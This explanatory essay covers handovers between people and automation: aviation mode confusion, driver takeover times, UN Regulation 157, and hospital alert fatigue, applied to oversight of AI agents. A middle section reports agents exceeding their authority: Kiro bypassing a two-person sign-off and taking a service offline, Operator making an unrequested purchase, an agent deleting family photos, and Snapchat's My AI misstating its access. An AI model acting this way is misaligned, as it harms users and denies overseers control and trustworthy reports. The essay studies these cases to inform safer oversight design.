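Operators can also mistake mode confusion for a breakdown. In October 2024, HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy survey ship, ran onto a reef off Samoa, caught fire and sank. All 75 people on board survived. The navy's Court of Inquiry found that the crew had tried to change course without realising that the autopilot was still engaged. When the autopilot kept the ship heading towards land, they thought the thrusters they were using to steer had failed.

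A failed thruster and an engaged autopilot looked the same to the crew, because in both cases the ship did not respond to their commands. They acted on a suspected thruster failure when they needed to switch off the autopilot. The inquiry also found weaknesses in training and planning, so a better display might not have prevented the grounding. But if a message had shown that the autopilot was blocking their commands, the crew would have known at once why the ship was not turning.

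### What the FAA found in 1996 and 2013

The Nagoya crash led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to examine whether other airliners had similar problems. Its team studied aircraft from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, drawing on accident and incident reports, research, and meetings with manufacturers, airlines and pilots. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), describes "a universal message of concern" about mode awareness in every aircraft type examined. Pilots commonly asked what the automation was doing, why it had done something and what it would do next.

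The team made 51 recommendations on design, training, regulation and research. It argued against treating each accident as an isolated human or machine error, because the same weaknesses appeared across manufacturers and airlines. This was evidence that mode problems were widespread, but it didn't show how often they occurred.

In September 2013, two months after the Asiana crash, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) published a second review, with 29 findings and 18 recommendations. The group included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, and Sarter and Woods were both members. It reported major improvements in design, training and operations since 1996, and the lowest accident rate in the history of commercial aviation, but it also found that pilots were still making mode errors.

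Regulators have since turned some of these lessons into requirements. US certification rules adopted in 2006 require new autopilot designs to show the current mode and any change of mode, and they do not accept the position of a selector switch as an indication. They also forbid an autopilot to create a hazard when a pilot pushes against it, which was the problem at Nagoya. A 2013 rule addressed human error with cockpit equipment more generally, and in 2022 the FAA issued guidance to airlines on managing the flight path. But aircraft stay in service for decades, so many pilots still fly designs that predate the newer certification rules.

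### Calling out mode changes

Airlines also try to prevent mode confusion by having pilots say each mode change aloud. One pilot reads the new mode from the display, and the other checks it. In principle, this forces somebody to look and gives the crew a second chance to catch a mistake.

Investigators have repeatedly recommended that pilots call out changes to the automation. After the Nagoya crash, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission wanted China Airlines to standardise its call-outs and have both pilots confirm mode changes. After the San Francisco crash, the NTSB asked Asiana to reinforce the call-outs that go with inputs to the automation. Nobody on Asiana flight 214 had noticed the HOLD label, and reading it aloud might have prompted the crew to think about the speed.

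But at Nagoya the captain said the mode aloud more than once, and it did not help. The first officer needed to know how to leave go-around mode and what would happen if he kept pushing the control wheel forward.

Simulator studies also give reasons for doubt. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots flying a simulated Boeing 747. The pilots watched the basic flight instruments far more than the mode display, and often failed to check modes they had selected or to notice automatic mode changes. A call-out rule might correct this, but in another eye-tracking study, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) found that crews did not consistently make the required call-outs and had other ways of keeping track of the automation.

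Calling out mode changes takes pilots little effort and probably catches some errors. But it can't be the main safeguard against unnoticed mode changes, because a pilot has to notice a change before calling it out.

### The spoken exchange of controls

Pilots follow a stricter script when they hand over control. In the version taught in the United States, the pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls." The other pilot answers "I have the flight controls" and takes hold of them, and the first repeats "You have the flight controls" before letting go. The repetition prevents a situation where both pilots are flying or neither is.

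A captain who has to intervene must take control without waiting for the first officer to offer it. China Airlines' rules in 1994 required the captain to take the controls at once in an emergency and call "I have controls", and the first officer to answer "Roger". At Nagoya, the captain said "I have got it" 58 seconds after the slip. The Commission judged that he had taken over too late, and by then the stabiliser was near its limit.

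The words established which pilot was flying but contained no information about the stabiliser. The captain needed a briefing for that, and hospital handoff protocols are designed to provide this kind of briefing. The spoken exchange is also only between people, and an autopilot can take part only through its signals, such as the alarm that sounds when it disconnects.

The exchange is supported more by long practice than by experiments, but it is easy to copy. A person who takes a task from an AI agent could receive confirmation that the agent has stopped acting, and the agent could require explicit acceptance before it starts again. The confirmation would have to come from the system that runs the agent's actions, because an agent can report that it has stopped while a command it started is still running.

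### Sharing control of a car

Showing who is in control is more complicated in a car because the driver can control the speed while the software keeps steering. The driver and the software were sharing control in this way before a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver of a Tesla that hit a house had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Despite its name, this system is only partial automation. The driver told first responders that the car was on "autopilot", the name of a different Tesla system. Data from the car showed that he had overridden the software by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

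According to the police affidavit, as reported in KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy area home* (2026), the car had slowed almost to a stop when the driver pressed the accelerator. Moments later it signalled for a left turn, but he pressed harder and the car did not complete the turn. Investigators found no sign that he braked in the last minute, and no stuck pedal or mechanical fault.

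Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, alleging that he drove recklessly. They point to web searches from the weeks before the crash in which he complained that the software was too timid. He said he remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and then the crash. Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and he tested negative for alcohol and common street drugs. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* suggests that he panicked and pressed the wrong pedal, but this is opinion.

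The data show how far he pressed the pedal but not why. He may have wanted to go faster, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or expected the software to keep handling the turn. Only the last would be mode confusion, and nothing published so far establishes that it happened. The NTSB's report does not suggest that the software was blameless, although Fortune (2026) presented it that way. The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published the report.

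Electrek explains that pressing the accelerator overrides the software's choice of speed but leaves the software steering, while pressing the brake switches the system off. It says many drivers often press the accelerator to hurry the car through empty junctions. These drivers get used to a state in which neither they nor the software has full control.

Drivers also take over without meaning to. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of them Tesla drivers. One said that most of his takeovers were accidental, because he tapped the brake by reflex when entering a corner. He also rested his elbow on the armrest to keep a steady pull on the wheel, which the car used to check that he was there. If he flinched and gripped harder, the car handed him control. "Oh, I didn't want it," he said. Another driver said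 that barely touching the brake switched the system off.

Perry and Ammari recruited volunteers through social media, other online channels and flyers at charging stations, so the interviews cannot show how common accidental takeovers are. The drivers could also report only the takeovers they had noticed, and people can miss them, as the Eastern Air Lines crew did near Miami in 1972.

### Agents with hidden authority

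A person may know that an AI agent is working but not know what it is allowed to do. If the agent uses someone's account, other systems may treat its actions as that person's own.

This happened with Kiro, the Amazon coding agent that inherited an engineer's access and bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. According to Wang and colleagues, it was assigned to fix a bug in 2025 and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. Amazon blamed the engineer's overly broad permissions and said the agent's autonomy was not at fault.

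The broad permissions are the important part of the handover because they gave the agent authority to change a live service, when the engineer probably meant to delegate only a bug fix. A two-person sign-off relies on a second person reviewing a change before it takes effect. If an agent can use an account that is exempt from the rule, it can skip that review, even though the rule seems to apply to everyone.

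Wang and colleagues found related problems among their 695 incidents. In 261, the agent did more than the user thought they had delegated, which was the most common problem of those they give counts for. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. He thought he had asked for a search, but the agent treated his request as an instruction to buy, much as a pilot's input can have a different effect in another mode. In 38 incidents, users could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or was about to do. One user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

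These counts come from publicly reported incidents, so they do not show how often agents exceed their authority in normal use. The coders could also count one incident under several headings.

Agents don't reliably report what they can do. Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. A permissions display should therefore get its information from the system that grants access, not from the agent.

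### Design choices

The best-supported design choice is to let a deliberate human input end the machine's control, whatever mode it is in. The Nagoya crash and the earlier incidents show the danger of not doing so. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that a specified pilot input disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode. Regulators in France, Japan and the United States ordered the modification that Airbus had only recommended.

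If the required input is too light, however, people will switch the machine off by accident, as Perry and Ammari's drivers did. A higher threshold prevents some of these mistakes but makes a deliberate takeover harder. Wherever the designer sets it, the machine should signal the change of control so clearly that the person cannot miss it. If a control overrides only part of the automation, as a Tesla's accelerator does, the display should also show which part the software still controls. This recommendation is based on how the controls work, since investigators have not established that confusion caused the Katy crash.

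Displays should describe what the machine is doing and what it has stopped doing. "Speed not controlled" would have been more useful to the Asiana crew than HOLD. The accidents and the eye-tracking studies support this, but they don't establish the best wording or layout. Some changes also need a signal that people can notice without looking at a particular display. After Nagoya, the NTSB asked for an alert that pilots could perceive whenever the stabiliser moved, and the Commission wanted a direct warning as the stabiliser approached a dangerous position.

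An agent should have its own account, with only the permissions its task needs, and sign-off rules should apply to that account no matter who started the task. Before work begins, the user should be able to see whether the agent is allowed only to read, or also to make changes or spend money. While the agent works, its log should show which actions it took and which the person took. The evidence for these measures comes from incidents like Kiro's and ordinary security practice, not from experiments comparing arrangements. The case for limiting permissions is the strongest, because the limits work even when nobody is looking at the display.

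## Giving the person enough time

A driver who understands that the car is handing over control still needs time to put down a phone, look up and work out what is happening. The time budget runs from the takeover request to the moment harm would occur if nobody acted. Takeover time starts at the same request and ends at the driver's first deliberate input. A budget shorter than the takeover time is too short, and a longer one may be too, because the driver still needs time after that first input to avoid whatever prompted the request.

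*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports a test-track experiment that timed the steps drivers take when a car hands back control. The 33 participants, all Volvo employees, sat in a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden driver in the back seat. They could read or use a phone until the car asked them to take over, either 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach a stationary balloon car. They switched the automation off by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel.

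| Average time after the request | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the dashboard display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| A hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First glance at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road from then on | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

The late group's "takeover time" ranges from 2.7 to 5.7 seconds, depending on which action ends the measurement. On average, these drivers put a hand on the wheel before they looked at the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, measures takeover time up to the first real steering or braking, because a hand can return to the wheel by reflex.

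### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies. These averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the average is of little use for any particular situation. Zhang and colleagues used three methods to find out what makes drivers faster or slower to take over.

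The first analysis compared conditions within the same study, such as driving with and without a phone in hand. This is the best way to isolate a cause, but each comparison used only 4 to 17 studies. The second looked for correlations across all the studies, which uses more data but can mislead. For example, studies with better simulators also tended to have older drivers. The third used a statistical model to estimate the effects of several factors together, and allowed for responses being slower overall in some studies than in others.

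| Factor | Within studies | Across studies | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower | 3.95 s at low urgency, 2.25 s at high | 59% slower at low urgency than at high |
| Device in the hand | 1.33 s slower | 3.61 s with, 2.54 s without | 26% slower |
| Other traffic | 0.49 s slower | 2.93 s with, 2.67 s without | 20% slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster | not tested | not tested |

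Handheld devices seem to slow drivers mostly because they occupy the hands. A visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a film on a mounted screen, slowed drivers by only 0.29 seconds in within-study comparisons. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent. They found no consistent effect of age, even though some studies compared drivers in their twenties with drivers of about 70.

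The practice effect is one reason to distrust the published averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same drivers experienced more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. The owner of a reliable car might go months without a request to take over, and would probably respond more like a first-time participant. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and nearly all of them come from simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

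Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, that took 1.14 seconds on average. That average doesn't establish how much time ordinary drivers need, because a company's test driver who is watching the road should be faster than a commuter reading a message. Liang and colleagues conclude that no single takeover time applies to all situations, and list 23 factors that affect how long a takeover takes.

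### Planning for the slowest drivers

If designers allow only the average takeover time, a large share of drivers will not have enough time even to resume control. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes a simulator study in which drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. The researchers, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, urged designers to plan for this range, not only the average.

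Takeover times bunch together at the fast end and trail off at the slow end. A lognormal distribution has this shape, and Pipkorn and colleagues used it to model their drivers' response times. It assumes that the logarithm of the takeover time follows the normal bell curve. If the takeover times have mean m and standard deviation s, the logarithm has variance σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and mean μ = ln m − σ²/2. The share of drivers who miss a budget of B seconds is then

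P(T > B) = 1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ)

where T is the takeover time and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, found in any statistics table.

The table uses an invented group of drivers whose times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, close to what some simulator studies report in moderate traffic. The last column uses an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation for comparison.

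| Time budget | Drivers who miss it (lognormal) | Drivers who miss it (bell curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 41% | 50% |
| 5 s | 9% | 9% |
| 7 s | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 0.0002% |

At 5 seconds the choice of curve makes no difference. At 10 seconds, the bell curve predicts between one and two late drivers in a million, and the lognormal predicts about 2,700. An experiment with 40 drivers could easily miss this difference, but it matters a great deal to a carmaker with a million customers.

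Conditions that slow the average driver usually make drivers' times vary more too. Across 397 of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected, the correlation between the mean and standard deviation was 0.82. If the mean and standard deviation in the example both doubled, to 6 and 3 seconds, 9 per cent of drivers would miss a 10-second budget, the same share that missed the 5-second budget before.

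The formula also covers only drivers who eventually respond. If 1 per cent are asleep and do not wake, at least 1 per cent will fail to respond in time, however long the budget. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about extreme cases, and decline to recommend a safe time budget based on their data. The calculation is better for comparing budgets than for predicting crashes.

### After the first input

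Drivers may need more than half a minute to steer steadily again after taking over from automation. *Transition to manual* (2014), by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another it did so when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. The driver then had to steer and control the speed for a minute before the automation came back on.

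For about the first 10 seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections and the car's position in the lane varied little. Merat and colleagues interpret this as a lag before drivers really resumed the task, rather than as good control. Drivers then made a burst of exaggerated corrections, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. A car covers about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds at 70 mph, the speed used in the simulator. When the automation had switched off because the driver was looking away, the driver's gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds.

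Some time budgets can still be shorter than 40 seconds. A driver can brake adequately long before their steering is back to normal, and nobody had to avoid anything in the first minute of these drives. But a car should avoid handing over control just before a sharp bend or a busy junction, even if the driver takes the wheel in time.

More time does not help a driver who doesn't realise they need to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable system that steered and controlled the speed. After 30 minutes, the car in front pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the drivers had explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent)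 crashed while looking at the object.

The car gave no warning, and the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected it to act. They had gone through the noticing and looking stages of a takeover, but had not understood that they had to act themselves. A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap between looking and acting. Drivers using partial automation showed little sign of looking at hazards later than when they drove manually, but they responded later and came closer to a collision.

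Pipkorn and colleagues recreated the stationary-car scenario but added a takeover request, and none of their 33 drivers crashed. The obstacle came into clear view about 3 seconds ahead, as it had for Victor's drivers, but by then Pipkorn's drivers knew from the request that they were driving. The comparison is between separate experiments, and the participants knew that they should be ready for a request. Zero crashes among 33 drivers is also compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 9 per cent. Still, the result suggests that a clear transfer of responsibility matters at least as much as having the driver's eyes on the road.

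### Why drivers with more time respond later

Drivers who have time to spare use it to check the mirrors, move the seat or finish a sentence, so a slower response when they have longer doesn't mean that less time would be better. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they feel they need to. A very fast takeover may be a sign of danger, since some experiments that gave drivers little time found hard braking and violent steering.

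The time left after the first input is a better guide. In an experiment included by Liang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave drivers four different time budgets at 60 km/h. The last column below shows each budget minus the average takeover time.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.1 s | 0.9 s |
| 7 s | 3.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 11 s | 3.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 15 s | 3.1 s | 11.9 s |

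The extra 12 seconds added only one second of delay, and Wu and colleagues recommended the longest time budget. Drivers in Pipkorn's early group also spent part of their extra time looking around, and their eyes settled on the road 3.6 seconds later than those of the late group. But they passed the obstacle more gently, with the late group's average peak sideways acceleration about 1.6 times as high as theirs.

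Liang and colleagues call the time left over the takeover buffer, and propose setting the budget in advance as

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic and from what the driver is doing, so it would request a takeover earlier if it detected a phone in the driver's hand. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the time budgets that researchers recommended and got an average buffer of 6 seconds. In one experiment they cite, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the experiment's target.

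If drivers need a buffer of 4 seconds after their first input, a 10-second budget leaves them 6 seconds to respond. In the earlier invented group, 4.4 per cent would take longer than 6 seconds, compared with 0.3 per cent who would take longer than 10. Keeping the failure rate at 0.3 per cent would require a 14-second budget.

The recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, and many are probably too low. In eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues list, the recommendation was at or above the longest budget tested. Those studies could show, for example, that 7 seconds was better than 4, but not that 7 was enough.

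A budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues suggest that outcomes improve as the budget grows, then slowly decline after a peak, because a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm or find it annoying. They present this curve as a hypothesis, and expect safety to stay high past the peak while comfort and efficiency suffer. In one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The evidence that budgets are too short is much stronger than the evidence that long ones are dangerous.

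The time a car can give its driver is often limited by how far ahead it can detect a problem. To give the driver 14 seconds at 120 km/h, the car has to recognise the problem 467 metres away. A car that cannot do this has to drive more slowly, get warnings from other vehicles or the road operator, or handle the problem itself.

### The ten-second rule

The best-known legal figure for takeover timing is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets approval rules for cars that drive themselves within a lane on motorway-type roads. The original 2021 rules limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the limit has been 130 km/h since January 2023. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation has 57 parties.

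The regulation requires a takeover request to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but does not specify a number of seconds. The car must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre to stop, but normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. Until then it must keep driving.

The car therefore waits ten seconds before it starts to stop, but the driver is not guaranteed ten seconds in every case. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to wait and then stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, a car that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², normally the hardest braking the regulation intends for this manoeuvre, needs about 19 seconds and 520 metres. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a fallen load, the car only has to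 make the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may start to stop at once.

The rule for planned events looks reasonable in light of the experiments. In the invented group, 20 per cent of drivers would not have responded after 4 seconds and would get a more insistent request. Nearly all would respond within 10 seconds. A driver as slow as the slowest in the Southampton study would find the car already stopping or stopped, but the delay would not have caused a crash. For unexpected events, how well the rule protects drivers depends on the car's sensors and emergency braking.

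The regulation is weaker on what drivers are doing before and after the request. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must switch off films and games on its own screens, but the driver can still use a phone. If the driver then takes hold of the wheel, the car must check that the driver is attentive before it gives up control, for instance by confirming that the driver is looking mainly at the road. This is a better test than checking only for a hand on the wheel, but the drivers who crashed in Victor's experiments would have passed it.

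The regulation allows, but does not require, the car to gradually withdraw its steering support after the handover to help the driver readjust. Merat's results suggest this would be useful, particularly for a driver who was looking away when the request came.

### When no budget is long enough

An AI agent can delete a database or send a payment in seconds, before a supervisor has time to read what it is about to do. The supervisor may also be in a meeting or asleep. Faster alerts cannot fix this. Designers also can't rely on takeover times from driving, because a driver usually has to brake or steer, while a supervisor may have to reconstruct an hour of the agent's work.

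An agent can usually pause without much harm, so a designer can create a time budget by delaying any action that is hard to undo. The agent submits the action, the system notifies a person, and the action doesn't run until the delay is over. The system that carries out the actions has to enforce the delay, because an agent could skip one that exists only in its instructions.

The formula for drivers can help choose the length of the delay. Suppose a supervisor takes 30 minutes on average to deal with a notification, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes because some messages arrive during meetings or at night. If the times are lognormal, the supervisor would fail to respond within a one-hour delay 12 per cent of the time, within a four-hour delay about 1 per cent of the time, and within a one-day delay about once in 9,000 times. An organisation could replace these invented numbers with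 its own measurements.

The exact length of the delay matters less than what happens when it runs out. If the action then goes ahead automatically, nobody checks it when a notification is missed, whereas if the action lapses without approval, a missed notification only delays it. Requiring approval suits actions such as deleting backups, where waiting another day rarely does harm. For ordinary deletions, the system can hide the files at once and keep a recoverable copy for a month, which gives people time to notice a mistake without interrupting them.

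Some actions, such as blocking a cyberattack that is spreading through a network, cannot wait for a person to check them. Naming someone as the supervisor does not give that person time to intervene, so the designer has to either limit what the machine can do or accept that it will act unchecked.

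## Signalling the handover without training people to ignore it

A time budget helps only if the person notices the request that starts it and takes it seriously. In cars, the main difficulty is getting the attention of a driver who is looking at a phone. Hospital software and AI agents send so many requests that people dismiss them without reading them.

### Sight, sound and vibration

A dashboard light is of little use to a driver who is looking elsewhere. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 experiments, found that drivers generally responded faster to takeover requests they could feel than to visual ones, especially when they were doing another visual task. Vibration at the hands often worked better than in the seat. Combining vibration with other signals could make responses faster still.

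*The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers’ Response Time* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how driving warnings of all kinds, not just takeover requests, affect response times. Compared with no warning, sounds shortened response times by 0.98 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95 per cent interval 0.34 to 1.61) and vibration by 0.77 (0.22 to 1.32). Visual warnings brought no significant benefit. The intervals overlap too much to rank sound above vibration, but the two together produced faster responses than single signals. Warnings that used all three senses did not produce significantly faster responses than those that used two.

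Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took control 1.41 seconds sooner with a sound or a vibration than with a visual request alone. A car at 120 km/h travels 47 metres in that time. However, each comparison drew on five or fewer studies.

Visual requests work better when they appear close to the driver's view of the road. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), drivers reacted faster and steered better when the request appeared on a head-up display, which projects it into their forward view, than when it appeared lower down. The effect was small, with the display's position accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in reaction times.

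### Telling the driver which way to go

A request can also carry information about what to do. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (Arabian, Goodridge and Merat, 2025) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. The car drove at 60 mph in the middle of three lanes until the screens went grey for about four seconds. When the view returned, the driver had to steer left or right to avoid a collision, and a truck made one side unsafe. A voice said "Left" or "Right" in the matching ear, or "Look" in both ears, either as the view returned or up to 0.6 seconds before. In one drive the spoken direction indicated the free lane, and in the other it indicated where the truck was.

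| What the voice named | Time to first steer | First steer correct | Peak sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The free lane | 0.51 s | 94% | 3.6 m/s² |
| The side with the truck | 0.55 s | 95% | 3.7 m/s² |
| No direction ("Look") | 0.93 s | 86% | 4.3 m/s² |

Drivers who heard a direction steered sooner and made fewer mistakes. But each faced 48 emergencies in about a quarter of an hour, so they were far more prepared than a commuter would be. They also knew what "Left" meant in each drive. A driver who hears it for the first time in months might steer towards the truck. Naming the free lane seems the better convention, because drivers found it less demanding, but the car must be sure the lane is free. A car that is handing over because its sensors have failed should probably just ask the driver to look.

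### Warning in stages

When a handover is predictable, the car can start with a less urgent message. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested this with 32 drivers approaching motorway exits in a simulator. One design gave a single request, while the other gave information, then a warning, then a command. With three stages, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, trusted the car more and reported less mental workload. The benefit was largest for drivers who waited for the command before acting, perhaps because they already knew from the earlier messages what was coming.

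In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) tried an early alert for situations with less time to take over. The alert told people that the car was uncertain before the car asked them to take over. The 60 participants felt better prepared and better understood the reason for the request. They took part online, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well they would have driven.

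Early messages can become a nuisance if most of them aren't followed by a takeover request. It helps if drivers can tell them apart from the request itself. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), which studies vibrations that inform drivers about road conditions, recommends using only one sense for routine information, because takeover requests usually combine several. Alerts that tell an inattentive driver to watch the road also need a distinct signal, so that drivers don't mistake them for takeover requests.

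### Showing uncertainty all the time

Some designers want the car to show continuously what it has detected or how confident it is, which could help with silent failures. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers through such failures in a simulator. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Others saw the car's planned path, both the boxes and the path, or neither.

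Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness higher than drivers who saw nothing extra and drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path. No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully. The study's statistical model links the displays to success through awareness, but drivers rated their own awareness, and those who had just avoided a pedestrian may have rated it higher because they had succeeded. Showing the planned path also made drivers trust the car more, which may not help when the car is about to fail.

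An older experiment found a clearer improvement in safety. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues gave half of their 34 drivers a picture of a heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog made the car less certain. All the drivers were searching for targets on a tablet when the car signalled them to take over, 7 seconds before a potential collision. Their minimum time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds with the heartbeat and 1.64 seconds without it, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. Drivers with the heartbeat made their first input only slightly sooner, after 2.09 seconds rather than 2.36, and that difference could be due to chance. The display seems to have helped them understand the situation before the request, so they drove better after it.

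In return, they had to keep checking the display, which took up 12 per cent of their viewing time before the request. They also reported more effort and got less done on the tablet, even when the car's confidence level was high. This defeats part of the purpose of conditional automation.

*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019) compared a continuous reliability display with a plain takeover request 6 seconds before the failure. The display appeared to do better when something on the road suggested that a failure was coming. A car cannot display uncertainty about a hazard it has detected no sign of, so a continuous display should supplement the takeover request.

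### Why harmless alerts weaken the important one

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in a 2005 laboratory search task, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

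The usual explanation is that people stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that when nearly every image is empty, people inspect less of each one before answering "absent". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) adds that they can also get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key. Expertise does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and in people looking for road hazards.

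It is also hard to fix. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), greater rewards for finding rare targets helped, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

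These percentages do not apply to AI agents, because reading an approval prompt differs from searching an X-ray. But the incentive is similar, since a person who approves quickly is nearly always right.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose a share p of cases is dangerous, and a system raises an alert for a share s of the dangerous cases and a share f of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that matter is then

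p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

If 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and the system flags 90 per cent of the dangerous cases and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, only about 1.8 per cent of its alerts will be for dangerous cases. A person who dismisses every alert will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but will miss every dangerous case the system flags.

### Alerts in hospitals

Clinicians have had this problem for decades, mostly with software that checks prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts.

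Many overrides are correct. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) found that clinicians at one large hospital overrode 73 per cent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Nanji and colleagues judged about 60 per cent of overrides appropriate across all the types of alert they studied, but the share varied widely by type. It was 98 per cent for duplicate-drug alerts and only 2 per cent for alerts that suggested another drug because of a patient's kidney function. The hospital could have dropped many of the duplicate-drug alerts at little risk, but clinicians were usually wrong when they overrode the kidney alerts.

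Repetition seems to be a major reason people ignore alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit, and also less likely when more of the reminders were repeats. But acceptance of newly introduced alerts did not decline over time, so people may be reacting to the number of alerts in front of them more than gradually becoming desensitised.

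Interrupting people with fewer alerts can help. In *Improving Acceptance of Computerized Prescribing Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (2006), Shah and colleagues let only the more serious alerts interrupt clinicians and displayed the other 71 per cent without stopping their work. Clinicians accepted 67 per cent of the alerts that interrupted them, a far higher rate than in most systems, though the study had no control group.

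*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction rules, only one of which ranked its alerts by severity. Clinicians accepted 29 per cent of moderately severe alerts at the hospital with ranking and 10 per cent at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100 per cent and 34 per cent, but the software at the hospital with ranking did not let clinicians continue with the dangerous combination. Other differences between the hospitals may also have contributed to the gaps.

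Blocking an action outright has its own risks. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a certain antibiotic. Clinicians changed course after 57 per cent of these alerts, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed needed treatment for four patients. A hard stop needs a quick way round it for cases its designers did not foresee.

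### An experiment with approval prompts

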